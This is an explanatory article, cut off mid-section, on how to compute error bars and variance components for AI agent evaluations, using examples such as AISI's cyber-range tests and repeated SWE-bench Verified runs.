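# Variance and clustered error bars in AI agent evaluations

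## What an agent's score estimates, and why repeated runs are not independent evidence

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as calling software tools, editing files, running commands or exchanging messages with a user, often over many steps. Evaluators give an agent tasks in a simulated or live environment, usually several times each, and report the share of attempts that succeed or fail. The same agent may finish a task in one attempt and fail it in the next, and a different set of tasks would have given a different share. Careful evaluators therefore add an error bar, a range of values that are plausible given the results. How wide it should be depends on what the score is meant to estimate, and evaluators do not always say what that is.

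In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous capabilities, published a typical result in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The test uses a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

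Suppose the agent has the same probability of finishing this attack on every attempt. If that probability were about 7%, only one in forty evaluations of ten attempts would have three or more finishes. If it were about 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. The exact binomial 95% interval for 3 of 10 is therefore about 7% to 65%, which rules out very little.

That interval is wide, and it applies to only one network. The same model could not complete AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment). No calculation on the ten attempts at The Last Ones could have predicted this failure, because every attempt involved the same machines with the same weaknesses.

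### Tasks, runs, seeds and families

A task is one problem or scenario, with its starting state and scoring rule. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, also called a "sample", "trial", "rollout" or "trajectory". AISI's result consists of ten runs of one task, The Last Ones.

An agent includes a scaffold as well as a model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as the software that tracks the state of the work, offers the model tools and turns its output into actions. A score belongs to one fixed configuration of model and scaffold, and even a small change to that configuration matters. For example, a month after its first report, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same Mythos Preview model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous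 AI cyber capability advancing?* For statistical purposes the newer checkpoint is a different agent, so its runs cannot be pooled with the earlier ones.

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. The model picks its words partly at random, and the environment can vary too, for example in its starting data, the behaviour of a simulated customer or the replies of a tool. An environment seed fixes these random parts of the environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also lists ambiguous task instructions, slow or rate-limited services, rules for retrying after an error, and scoring by approximate matching as sources of variation. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware that does not compute identically each time.

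Tasks also come in families, each built from one template, code repository or setting. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses a benchmark of five business settings, including retail and banking support, with roughly a hundred tasks in each. The tasks in a setting share their tools and starting state, so an agent that misreads a retail tool may well misread it in dozens of retail tasks. Statisticians call any group of results that may be correlated in this way a cluster, whether the results come from a family of tasks or from repeated runs of one task.

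The failure rate is the share of runs that the test counts as failures, so it depends on the scoring rule as well as the agent. For example, Mustahsan and colleagues stopped each query after 120 seconds and marked timeouts as wrong answers. This choice is defensible, but it would give a slow agent a higher failure rate than a longer time limit would.

### Where the usual error bar comes from

Take a single run that fails with probability p, and write 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The variance of that result, its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p). It is largest when p is one half and shrinks to nothing when the outcome is certain. Now take n runs. If they are independent, meaning that knowledge of how one run ended leaves the odds for every other run unchanged, their variances add up to np(1 − p). The failure rate is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n squared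 and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the standard deviation that the rate would show if somebody repeated the whole evaluation many times:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for scores of 0 or 1, with the observed rate in place of the unknown p. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate. With 30 failures in 100 independent runs, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 21% to 39%. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve the interval's width.

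The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results approach. Ten results are too few to rely on this approximation. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the recipe gives 2% to 58%, which is narrower than the exact interval and too low. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that the approximation usually understates uncertainty dramatically on small samples, and its subtitle advises against using it below a few hundred datapoints. The exact interval avoids this problem but still requires independent runs.

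If someone repeated an evaluation many times and computed a 95% interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This share is the method's coverage, and it is well defined only once we specify what counts as repeating the evaluation. For an agent tested on a set of tasks, repeating the evaluation can mean two things.

### The fixed-task rate and the population rate

An evaluator can repeat an evaluation by running the same tasks again or by running new tasks of the same kind. Scores from the same tasks will scatter around the fixed-task rate, which is the success rate the agent would have on exactly those tasks if the evaluator ran each one an unlimited number of times. Scores from new tasks will scatter around the population rate, which is the agent's success rate over the wider set of tasks from which the tested ones are a sample.

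*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, makes the same distinction. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed benchmark and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. Its data come from 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, but the distinction also applies to agents, with benchmark accuracy corresponding to the fixed-task rate and generalized accuracy to the population rate.

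The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy affects the error bar. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's own summary, compares methods on one of the three benchmarks. The common method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the same data can be enough to tell which model is better on the first measure but not on the second.

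The population rate and the fixed-task rate can also differ. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that meets only two tasks. It meets the first three quarters of the time and completes it with probability 20%, and it meets the second one quarter of the time and completes it with probability 80%. Its population success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. A benchmark with one copy of each task has a fixed-task rate of 50%, and more runs will not bring that rate closer to 35%.

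The sources of error depend on which rate is being estimated. For the fixed-task rate, the only source is random variation between runs. Differences in task difficulty add no error, because the average already includes every task in question. The population rate has a second source of error, which is chance in which tasks were included in the test.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on small coding agents, one of which attempted 128 tasks in two sessions of 512 runs each and solved about 19.5% of the runs. The formula for independent runs gives a standard error of 1.75 points for one session. But 83 of the tasks went unsolved in all eight runs and 10 were solved in all eight, so most tasks showed no variation between runs, and the error estimated from the variation within tasks is 1.01 points. That is the right figure for the agent's success rate on these 128 tasks.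 An estimate for coding tasks in general must also account for which tasks were sampled, and the same data then imply an error of about 3 points, even under the favorable assumption that the 128 tasks are independent of one another.

Milletarì and Kundu find the same pattern in a simulation, where the true probabilities are known. They assigned each of 20 tasks a random success probability between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each task. The formula that treats all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. The standard error from randomness between runs alone was 2.0 points, and the correct standard error for the population success rate was 7.3 points.

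In both examples, the pooled formula gives an error bar that is too wide for the fixed-task rate and too narrow for the population rate, so pooling several runs of each task gives a correct error bar for neither. With a single run of each task and independent tasks, the pooled formula does fit the population rate, which agrees with NIST's finding. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula over all runs of all tasks, even though the same protocol later treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population and gives a variance with a component that extra runs do not reduce.

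Some papers report both kinds of error and label them. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) has some agents write software libraries that other agents must then build on. It reports its main score with an interval for repeated execution of the same fixed evaluation, and its pass rates and costs with standard errors clustered by task, which allow for correlation between results on the same task.

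A claim about an agent may generalise over scaffolds as well as tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably agent leaderboards preserve the order of their entries, on a scale where 1 means that only lasting differences decide the ranking. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 across the benchmarks they analysed when the entries were complete systems, each a model with its own scaffold. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.84 for claims about the underlying models, whichever scaffold they use. If a model happens to suit its scaffold, that advantage is real for a customer buying the pair but is noise in a claim about the model alone.

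### Why fifty runs of one task add so little

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 50 times on one task and it succeeds 25 times. This estimates the agent's success rate on that task tolerably well, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64%. But the agent might succeed every time or never on the next task. Whatever made the first task hard or easy for this agent, perhaps a misleading comment in the code or a familiar tool, was present in all 50 runs, so the evaluator has observed only one such circumstance.

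Milletarì and Kundu distinguish two situations, and repeated runs of a task are independent in only one of them. Once the task and its success probability are fixed, the runs are independent, because each starts afresh and nothing passes from one to the next. When the runs are used to learn about tasks in general, the task's success probability is unknown and all its runs share it, so the first result carries information about the second. Using the numbers from their two-task example, a run on a fresh task succeeds 35% of the time. If that run succeeds, the task is probably the easier one, and the chance that a second run of the same task succeeds rises to about 54%. The runs therefore do not meet the definition of independence given earlier.

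The more the runs of a task agree, the less each repeated run adds. The intraclass correlation measures this agreement. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a coding agent's seven later runs gave the same result as the first on 93 of 128 tasks. AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six in every run. AISI warns that a bigger sample could include long tasks that models find harder or easier. Running the same six tasks again would not resolve that uncertainty.

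The same reasoning applies to tasks from the same family. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives the example of reading tests, where several questions about one passage give less information than the same number of questions about different passages.

Agent tasks are not actually drawn at random from a wider set. Miller calls his population of questions hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and Milletarì and Kundu call random sampling a modelling assumption that benchmark construction does not guarantee. Hardy and colleagues define the population more modestly, as the tasks that the same process of construction and grading would produce, and add that success on new tasks of that kind does not establish that a benchmark represents real use. The lack of random sampling is a fair objection, but it does not justify pooling the runs. Any claim about untested tasks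 needs some link between them and the tested ones, and random sampling is about the most favourable link available. If the tested tasks are unrepresentative, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval for the population rate suggests, and extra runs do not reduce it.

### Test results in safety arguments

People often argue that a system is safe to release because the agent misbehaved in few of many test runs, and so will seldom misbehave in use. Users will bring different tasks from the evaluators', so this argument depends on the failure rate across the whole population of tasks. Consider a test of 100 unrelated tasks with 50 runs each, in which 2% of the 5,000 runs fail. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. But if all the failures came from two tasks on which the agent failed every time, the test has in effect found 2 bad tasks in 100, and the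 exact interval is about 0.2% to 7%. If a regulator set a limit of 3%, the first interval would fall entirely below it, while the second would extend well above it. A later section covers tests in which no run fails.

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies certificates for how much agent scoring one can safely hand to an automated judge. A certificate that treated runs as independent was too optimistic on a real collection of results with many, strongly similar runs per task. The paper notes that this was only one collection and that the finding may not hold for others.

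Claims that an agent can do something dangerous need much less evidence. Three finishes in ten runs are enough for AISI to conclude that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and the width of the interval hardly affects that conclusion. Claims of inability are more fragile. AISI cautioned in April that the failure on Cooling Tower did not necessarily show weakness against operational technology, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. By May, the newer checkpoint had finished the whole attack. AISI has also left its networks out of its estimates of how long a task models can complete, because there are only two.

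AISI's networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. More runs on these networks would not answer that. AISI plans to build new ones with defences.

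## Separating variance from tasks, environment seeds and repeated runs

To narrow an error bar, an evaluator can write more tasks, prepare more versions of each task's environment, or run the agent more times in the existing environments. Extra runs need only computing time, whereas somebody has to write each new task and check its scoring. Which option is worth doing depends on how much of the error comes from each source, which we can estimate with a simple model of the score.

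### Four parts of a score

The model writes the result of one run, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, as a sum:

score = overall mean + task effect + environment-seed effect + run noise

The overall mean is the population success rate. The task effect is the difference between the agent's success probability on this task and that mean, and the seed effect is the further change from a particular version of the environment. Run noise is whatever remains. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time overall, 70% of the time on a certain refund task, and 50% of the time on that task when the simulated customer is impatient. A successful run with the impatient customer, scored as 1, then splits into 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.5.

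Over many tasks and seeds, the last three parts each average zero, with variances V_task, V_env and V_run. The parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single run is V_task + V_env + V_run. This result doesn't require the effects to be normally distributed. Mustahsan and colleagues assume normal distributions in their version of the model, although a score of 0 or 1 cannot be normally distributed. Milletarì and Kundu get the same kind of result by assuming only that the success probabilities have finite variance.

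When scores are 0 or 1, the three variances must add up to p(1 − p), where p is the population rate, so lowering one without changing the rate raises another. Miller uses this to warn against turning down the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between repeated answers is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance between repeated answers falls to zero and the variance between questions rises to 1/4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar shift in comparisons of pairs of models on the coding benchmark CRUXEval. Noise between repeated answers dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and differences between questions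 dominated at 0.2, while the total variance stayed about the same.

### The variance of the average

Now let an evaluator test T tasks, give each task S seeds of its own, and run the agent R times on each seed. The average score contains the average of T task effects, the average of TS seed effects and the average of TSR pieces of run noise. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n, so

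Var(average) = V_task/T + V_env/(TS) + V_run/(TSR)

The standard error is the square root of this. The number of tasks is in all three denominators, the number of seeds in two, and the number of runs per seed in one.

Suppose V_task = 0.10, V_env = 0.004 and V_run = 0.10, with two seeds per task and five runs per seed. With 40 tasks, the three terms are 0.0025, 0.00005 and 0.00025, which add up to 0.0028 and give a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Doubling the number of tasks to 80 lowers the standard error to 3.7 points. Keeping 40 tasks and doubling the runs per seed also takes 800 runs in total, but lowers the standard error only to 5.2 points.

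For the fixed-task rate the first term drops out, which at 40 tasks leaves a standard error of 1.7 points.

### Seeds that every task shares

The formula counts TS seed effects because every task has its own seeds. Evaluators often economise here. They may use the same simulated customer for all tasks, or restore one snapshot of a server before every run. If that snapshot has a slow search tool, every task that needs search becomes harder at once. The average then contains only S seed effects, however many tasks there are:

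Var(average) = V_task/T + V_env/S + V_run/(TSR)

With the same numbers as before, the standard errors for the population rate are as follows.

| Number of tasks | Separate seeds for each task | Two seeds shared by all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 80 | 3.7 points | 5.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 4.5 points |

In this example, the seeds account for only 2% of the variance of a single run, but when all tasks share them, they account for 59% of the variance of the average at 80 tasks. The effect is even larger for the fixed-task rate, whose standard error at 40 tasks rises from 1.7 points to 4.7.

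Using more seeds and fewer runs of each lowers the floor without adding runs. For example, going from two shared seeds with five runs each to ten with one run each lowers it from 4.5 points to 2.0.

These figures assume the worst case, in which a seed helps or hurts all tasks by the same amount. An impatient customer may cause a refund task to fail but make no difference to a change of address. Only the part of the seed effect that is common to all tasks stays at V_env/S, and the rest averages out as tasks are added. Sharing a seed number also doesn't guarantee shared conditions. If seed 7 only initializes a random number generator, it may produce an impatient customer in one task and a patient one in the next, so the tasks behave as if they had separate seeds.

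Hardy and colleagues prove a matching result for scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the variance terms divided by the number of tasks, so a leaderboard that tests each model in two or three scaffolds still has the error that comes from using so few. They estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Repeating an evaluation with the same seeds does not show how much the results depend on the choice of seeds. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) gives an example with 120 tasks, though its seeds are the starting samples of an evolutionary search rather than versions of an environment. The number of solved tasks had a standard deviation of 0.19 across four repetitions from one stored set of starting samples, and 2.24 across three freshly drawn sets, about twelve times as much. Standard deviations from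 three or four repetitions are rough, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. An error bar based on the first figure would have been far too narrow.

The statistical model has no variance term for choices that the evaluator always keeps the same, such as the time limit and scoring method. These choices shift every score together, so adding tasks, seeds or runs does not average out their effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that researchers either repeat the test under several such choices or report, alongside the score, how much it depends on them.

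### Task families

Task families add one more part to the score, a family effect with variance V_family. If T tasks come in equal numbers from F families, and each task has its own seeds, the formula becomes

Var(average) = V_family/F + V_task/T + V_env/(TS) + V_run/(TSR)

Here V_task is the variance between tasks of the same family. As with the shared seeds, adding tasks to the same families does not shrink the family term, so writing hundreds of new tasks for the same five repositories leaves V_family/5 unchanged.

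### Estimating the components from a table of results

Evaluators can estimate these variances by analysis of variance, which compares the spread of results at each level. The table below has four tasks, two separate seeds per task and five runs per seed. Four tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they keep the arithmetic short.

| Task | Successes with first seed | Successes with second seed | Task average |
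|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |

The calculation starts with runs that share a task and a seed, because only run noise can make these differ. If a share p of a group's five runs succeeded, their squared distances from p add up to 5p(1 − p). These sums total 4.0 over the eight groups. Each group has four degrees of freedom, because estimating its mean uses one, so the eight groups have 32. Dividing 4.0 by 32 gives V_run = 0.125.

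The next component is V_env, the variance from environment seeds. For task A, the two seed averages are 1.0 and 0.8, and their variance is 0.02. The variances for the other three tasks are 0.18, 0.08 and 0, so the mean across all four is 0.07. This mean overestimates V_env because two averages of five runs would differ somewhat even if the seeds had no effect. Run noise contributes V_run/5 = 0.025, so V_env = 0.07 − 0.025 = 0.045.

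The last step applies the same reasoning to tasks. The variance of the four task averages is 0.153. Seeds contribute V_env/2 to it and run noise contributes V_run/10, for a total of 0.035. Subtracting this leaves V_task = 0.118, so the variance of the task averages overestimates V_task by about 30%.

The overstatement can be much larger than that. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, V_task is zero. With two runs per task, though, some task averages will by chance be 0, some 0.5 and some 1, and their variance will be about 0.125, all of it run noise. Adding tasks does not help, because the bias is the same for every task. Wang checked this on 500 mathematics problems with 1,000 answers each, enough to approximate the true values well. With only five answers per problem and no subtraction, the error in the variance components for the difference between two models was about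 70%, even in samples of 2,000 problems. Wang corrects this with the subtraction shown in the table above, which takes a few lines of code.

The subtraction is needed only to find where the error comes from or to predict what a different design would achieve. To get the standard error for the population rate, an evaluator should use the uncorrected variance of 0.153, which already includes each source in the right proportion. Dividing it by four tasks and taking the square root gives the correct standard error, 19.6 points, whereas the formula for 40 independent runs would give 7.9. This shortcut works only if the tasks are independent, which they are not if they share seeds or belong to the same task family.

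The subtraction can give a negative number when the true component is small and the seed averages happen to lie closer together than run noise alone would suggest. Researchers usually report zero in that case, but with few seeds, this is weak evidence that the environment does not matter. Tables with unequal numbers of runs need more care, and a later section covers regression models that handle them.

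### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

Suppose now that an evaluator runs each task K times, with a fresh seed each time. The variance within a task is then V_env + V_run, which can be written as V_within. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = V_task/(V_task + V_within)

The task share of total variance is also the correlation between two runs of the same task, since the task effect is all they share. In the example with V_task = 0.10, it is 0.10/0.204, or 0.49.

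The variance of the average over TK runs is V_task/T + V_within/(TK). If all the runs were independent, it would be (V_task + V_within)/(TK). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × ICC

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where people from the same district correspond to runs of the same task. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the error bar widens by the square root of the design effect. A design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22% wider.

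The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. Ten runs on each of 40 tasks with an ICC of 0.49 have a design effect of 5.4, so the 400 runs give about as much precision as 74 independent runs. The formula also works for differences between two agents. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies it to pairs of runs on the same task, using the ICC of the differences instead of the ICC of the scores.

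K runs of a task are worth K/(1 + (K − 1) × ICC) independent runs, which approaches but never exceeds 1/ICC as K grows. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, the ICC is one third, so repeated answers to a question are never worth more than three independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged the same item ten times. The ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

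The same arithmetic applies to families of related questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models, without tools, on industrial maintenance questions generated from a set of rules, about 45 questions per rule. A model that gets one question from a rule right usually gets the others right too. The average ICC is 0.90 and the design effect is about 40, so several thousand questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones, only a tenth more than the number of rules. For a model that scores 75%, the confidence interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. The paper concludes that the benchmark cannot separate its three leading models, which lie within one point of each other. That may well be right, but the width of one model's interval is not enough to show it, because the models answered the same questions and a paired comparison would be more precise.

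When tasks have different numbers of runs, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests using the average number in the formula. This works well if the numbers are similar. But suppose ten tasks have one run each, ten others have 19, and all runs of a task agree. The average is 10, so the formula gives a design effect of 10. The true design effect for the average over all runs is about 18, because the ten tasks with 19 runs supply 190 of the 200 runs.

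Mustahsan and colleagues use the ICC differently. They treat a high value as a sign of a consistent agent, and argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves as well. But the ICC also depends on how much the tasks differ. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has an ICC of zero, even though most users would want such an agent. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC can come from tasks of similar difficulty. It therefore seems better to report V_within separately, as they also recommend, and to use the ICC only to judge how useful repeated runs are.

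Their ICC estimates are also biased upward because they use the raw spread of task averages without subtracting run noise. For GPT-4o with web search on the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, the ICC was 0.648 with two runs per question, 0.587 with eight and 0.561 with 64. They attribute the fall to estimates from few runs overstating the differences between questions, and advise 8 to 16 runs for the easier levels of GAIA and 32 for the hardest. If the value at 64 runs is nearly right, the bias alone predicts about 0.64 at two runs and 0.58 at eight, close to what they found. So most of the slow convergence comes from the estimator. Subtracting run noise would make the estimate from two runs per question roughly right on average, though still noisy.

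An ICC also means little unless the reader knows what the groups are. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) group runs by the agent's configuration, for example its model, its time budget and the information it gets. They ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four scientific tasks. For the three tasks they pooled, the ICC was 0.46 among runs that made a genuine attempt, so 54% of the variance was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Wiedmann and colleagues subtracted each task's average before pooling so that differences between tasks wouldn't look like differences between configurations. The ICC therefore doesn't measure how much tasks differ.

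Wiedmann and colleagues used scores that were not limited to 0 and 1, so a few disastrous runs can dominate the sum of squared distances. The ICC falls to 0.39 when those runs are included. Wiedmann and colleagues report the ICC both with and without them because excluding runs based on how they ended can also introduce bias.

### When the design cannot separate the sources

With one run per task, every task average is 0 or 1, and its variance is the sum of V_task, V_env and V_run, which no calculation can split. An agent that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others produces the same kind of data as one that solves each task 30% of the time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor." If tasks are independent, the sum is enough to estimate the standard error of the population rate, but not the ICC or the standard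 error of the fixed-task rate. The evaluator also cannot tell whether repeated runs would help.

Hardy and colleagues had this problem with leaderboard data, where the same model and scaffold rarely attempt the same task twice. Their statistical model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale the residual variance is fixed at π²/3, about 3.3. That value follows from the mathematical form they chose, so it doesn't measure how much an agent's results vary between runs. Their analysis also can't separate run noise from effects specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task.

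Running each task twice is enough for a first estimate of the variance within tasks. The estimate is half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on 20 tasks out of 100, it is 0.10.

If the seed also changed between the two runs, as it does in many evaluations, that 0.10 is V_env and V_run together. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, repeated its whole evaluation three times with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent each time. The standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. We can't tell from these figures how much of the variation came from the user and how much from the agent. This doesn't matter for the error bar, provided that each task has its own seeds, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether the agent behaves erratically or the simulated users vary widely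 in difficulty.

The paper does isolate one other source of variance, the language model that judges the results. The judge scored the same recorded runs three times, and the standard deviation was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. For Kimi 2.6, the judge alone seems noisier than the whole evaluation. The most likely explanation is that three repetitions are too few to measure a standard deviation well, though the two measurements may also have used different model settings.

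To separate V_env from V_run, the evaluator has to repeat runs with the seed held fixed, as in the table of four tasks. Fixing the seed does not make an agent deterministic. In *The Price of an Explanation*, eight runs used the same starting samples and search seed, but scores still differed across runs on 23 of the 120 tasks because the model provider did not return the same responses each time.

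When tasks share seeds, the effect of the seed can instead be checked by comparing each seed's average score over all tasks. In the earlier example with 40 tasks and two shared seeds, run noise alone would give the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of about 3 points. With V_env = 0.004, the standard deviation is about 9 points. Two seeds give only one such difference, so the estimate of V_env is very rough. If all tasks share a single seed, there is nothing to compare, and the standard error in the example would be at least 6.3 points without any sign of this in the results.

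### Scenarios, instances and samples

Milletarì and Kundu's November 2026 framework divides an evaluation into three levels. Scenarios are families of tasks, each defined by its tools and the initial state of the environment. Instances are individual tasks, and samples are runs.

For M tasks with N samples each, the variance of the average pass rate is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of samples, divided by (MN)². A sample paired with itself contributes v + q, where v is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks and q is the average variance within a task. Two different samples of the same task contribute v, because they have the same success probability. Samples of different tasks contribute nothing. Each task has N pairs of the first type and N(N − 1) of the second, so the sum is M(Nq + N²v), and the variance of the average is v/M + q/(MN).

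This is the four-part formula with V_env and V_run merged into q. Milletarì and Kundu treat randomness in the environment and the user as part of the sample, which is accurate if every sample gets a fresh environment. With several runs on each seed, the samples of a task are not equally correlated, but this barely matters when V_env is as small as 0.004.

Shared seeds are a bigger problem, because samples of different tasks then covary, and the framework sets that covariance to zero. In the example with 40 tasks and two shared seeds, its formula gives a standard error of 5.3 points when the true one is 6.9. Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work, but their definition of a scenario makes the issue hard to avoid, since all its tasks begin from the same initial state. A flaw in that state affects every task in the scenario and only shows up when the scenario is compared with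 others.

The framework also covers pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Evaluators have to calculate these for each task before averaging across tasks. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another has an average pass^2 of 34%, but squaring its average success rate gives 25%. The error bar for the population then depends on how much pass^k varies between tasks, so evaluators can't use V_task for the ordinary pass rate.

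Estimating pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the kth power is also biased when there are few runs. If 10 of 20 attempts succeed, this method gives a 3.1% chance of five successes in a row. The unbiased estimate is 1.6%, the share of all groups of five recorded attempts that contain only successes. With either method, if an agent fails all 20 attempts, the estimated standard error for that task is zero, although the agent's true success rate may be several percent.

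Milletarì and Kundu say that the same variance formula works one level up, with scenarios as the units instead of tasks. In their results for Qwen-3.8-27b before fine-tuning, the average pass rates in the five business scenarios were 53%, 48%, 46%, 64% and 48%, each with a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The overall average is 52%. Its standard error is 1.5 points if these five businesses are the only ones of interest. If they represent business settings in general, the standard error is 3.3 points, estimated from the spread between the five averages. With only five scenarios, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 1.96 and runs from about 43% to 61%. Doubling the number of tasks in each scenario would only lower the standard error from 3.3 points to about 3.1.

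## How large each source of variance is, and how many tasks and runs it calls for

An evaluator needs actual variances to plan with the formulas in the last section. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated runs discussed here, 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In each of this benchmark's 500 tasks, an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project, and automated tests check the fix.

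### Ten sweeps of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding) and the larger coding model Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They tested each of these six agents at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0, which makes twelve configurations, and ran each configuration through the benchmark ten times. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each configuration's ten benchmark scores.

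| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst sweeps of each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap grows with the number of sweeps, so the standard deviation, which had a median of 1.5 points, is more useful for planning. If an agent with that standard deviation runs the benchmark twice, the two scores will differ by two points or more about a third of the time, and by three or more about one time in six. Many papers report improvements of this size from a single run per task, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn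 that some of them may be noise.

Scores still varied between runs at temperature 0. Runs at that setting should in principle be identical, but servers round numbers differently depending on their hardware and the other requests they are handling. The standard deviation stayed the same for two of the six agents and rose for the other four, although ten sweeps are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores noisier. Retries give a clearer check, because they would not help if every run were identical. For Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts was 24.9 percentage points higher than the share solved in a single attempt.

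A small difference early in a run can decide how it ends. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, on a task in the Django web framework, produced the same first 93 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Then one planned to search for a particular class and looked in a single file, while the other planned to check the source code and searched a whole directory. The first edited the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, which is still very early in a run.

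Lowering the temperature can also change the performance an evaluator wants to measure. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to narrow the error bar may be testing a worse agent than the one people will use.

### Splitting one score into its parts

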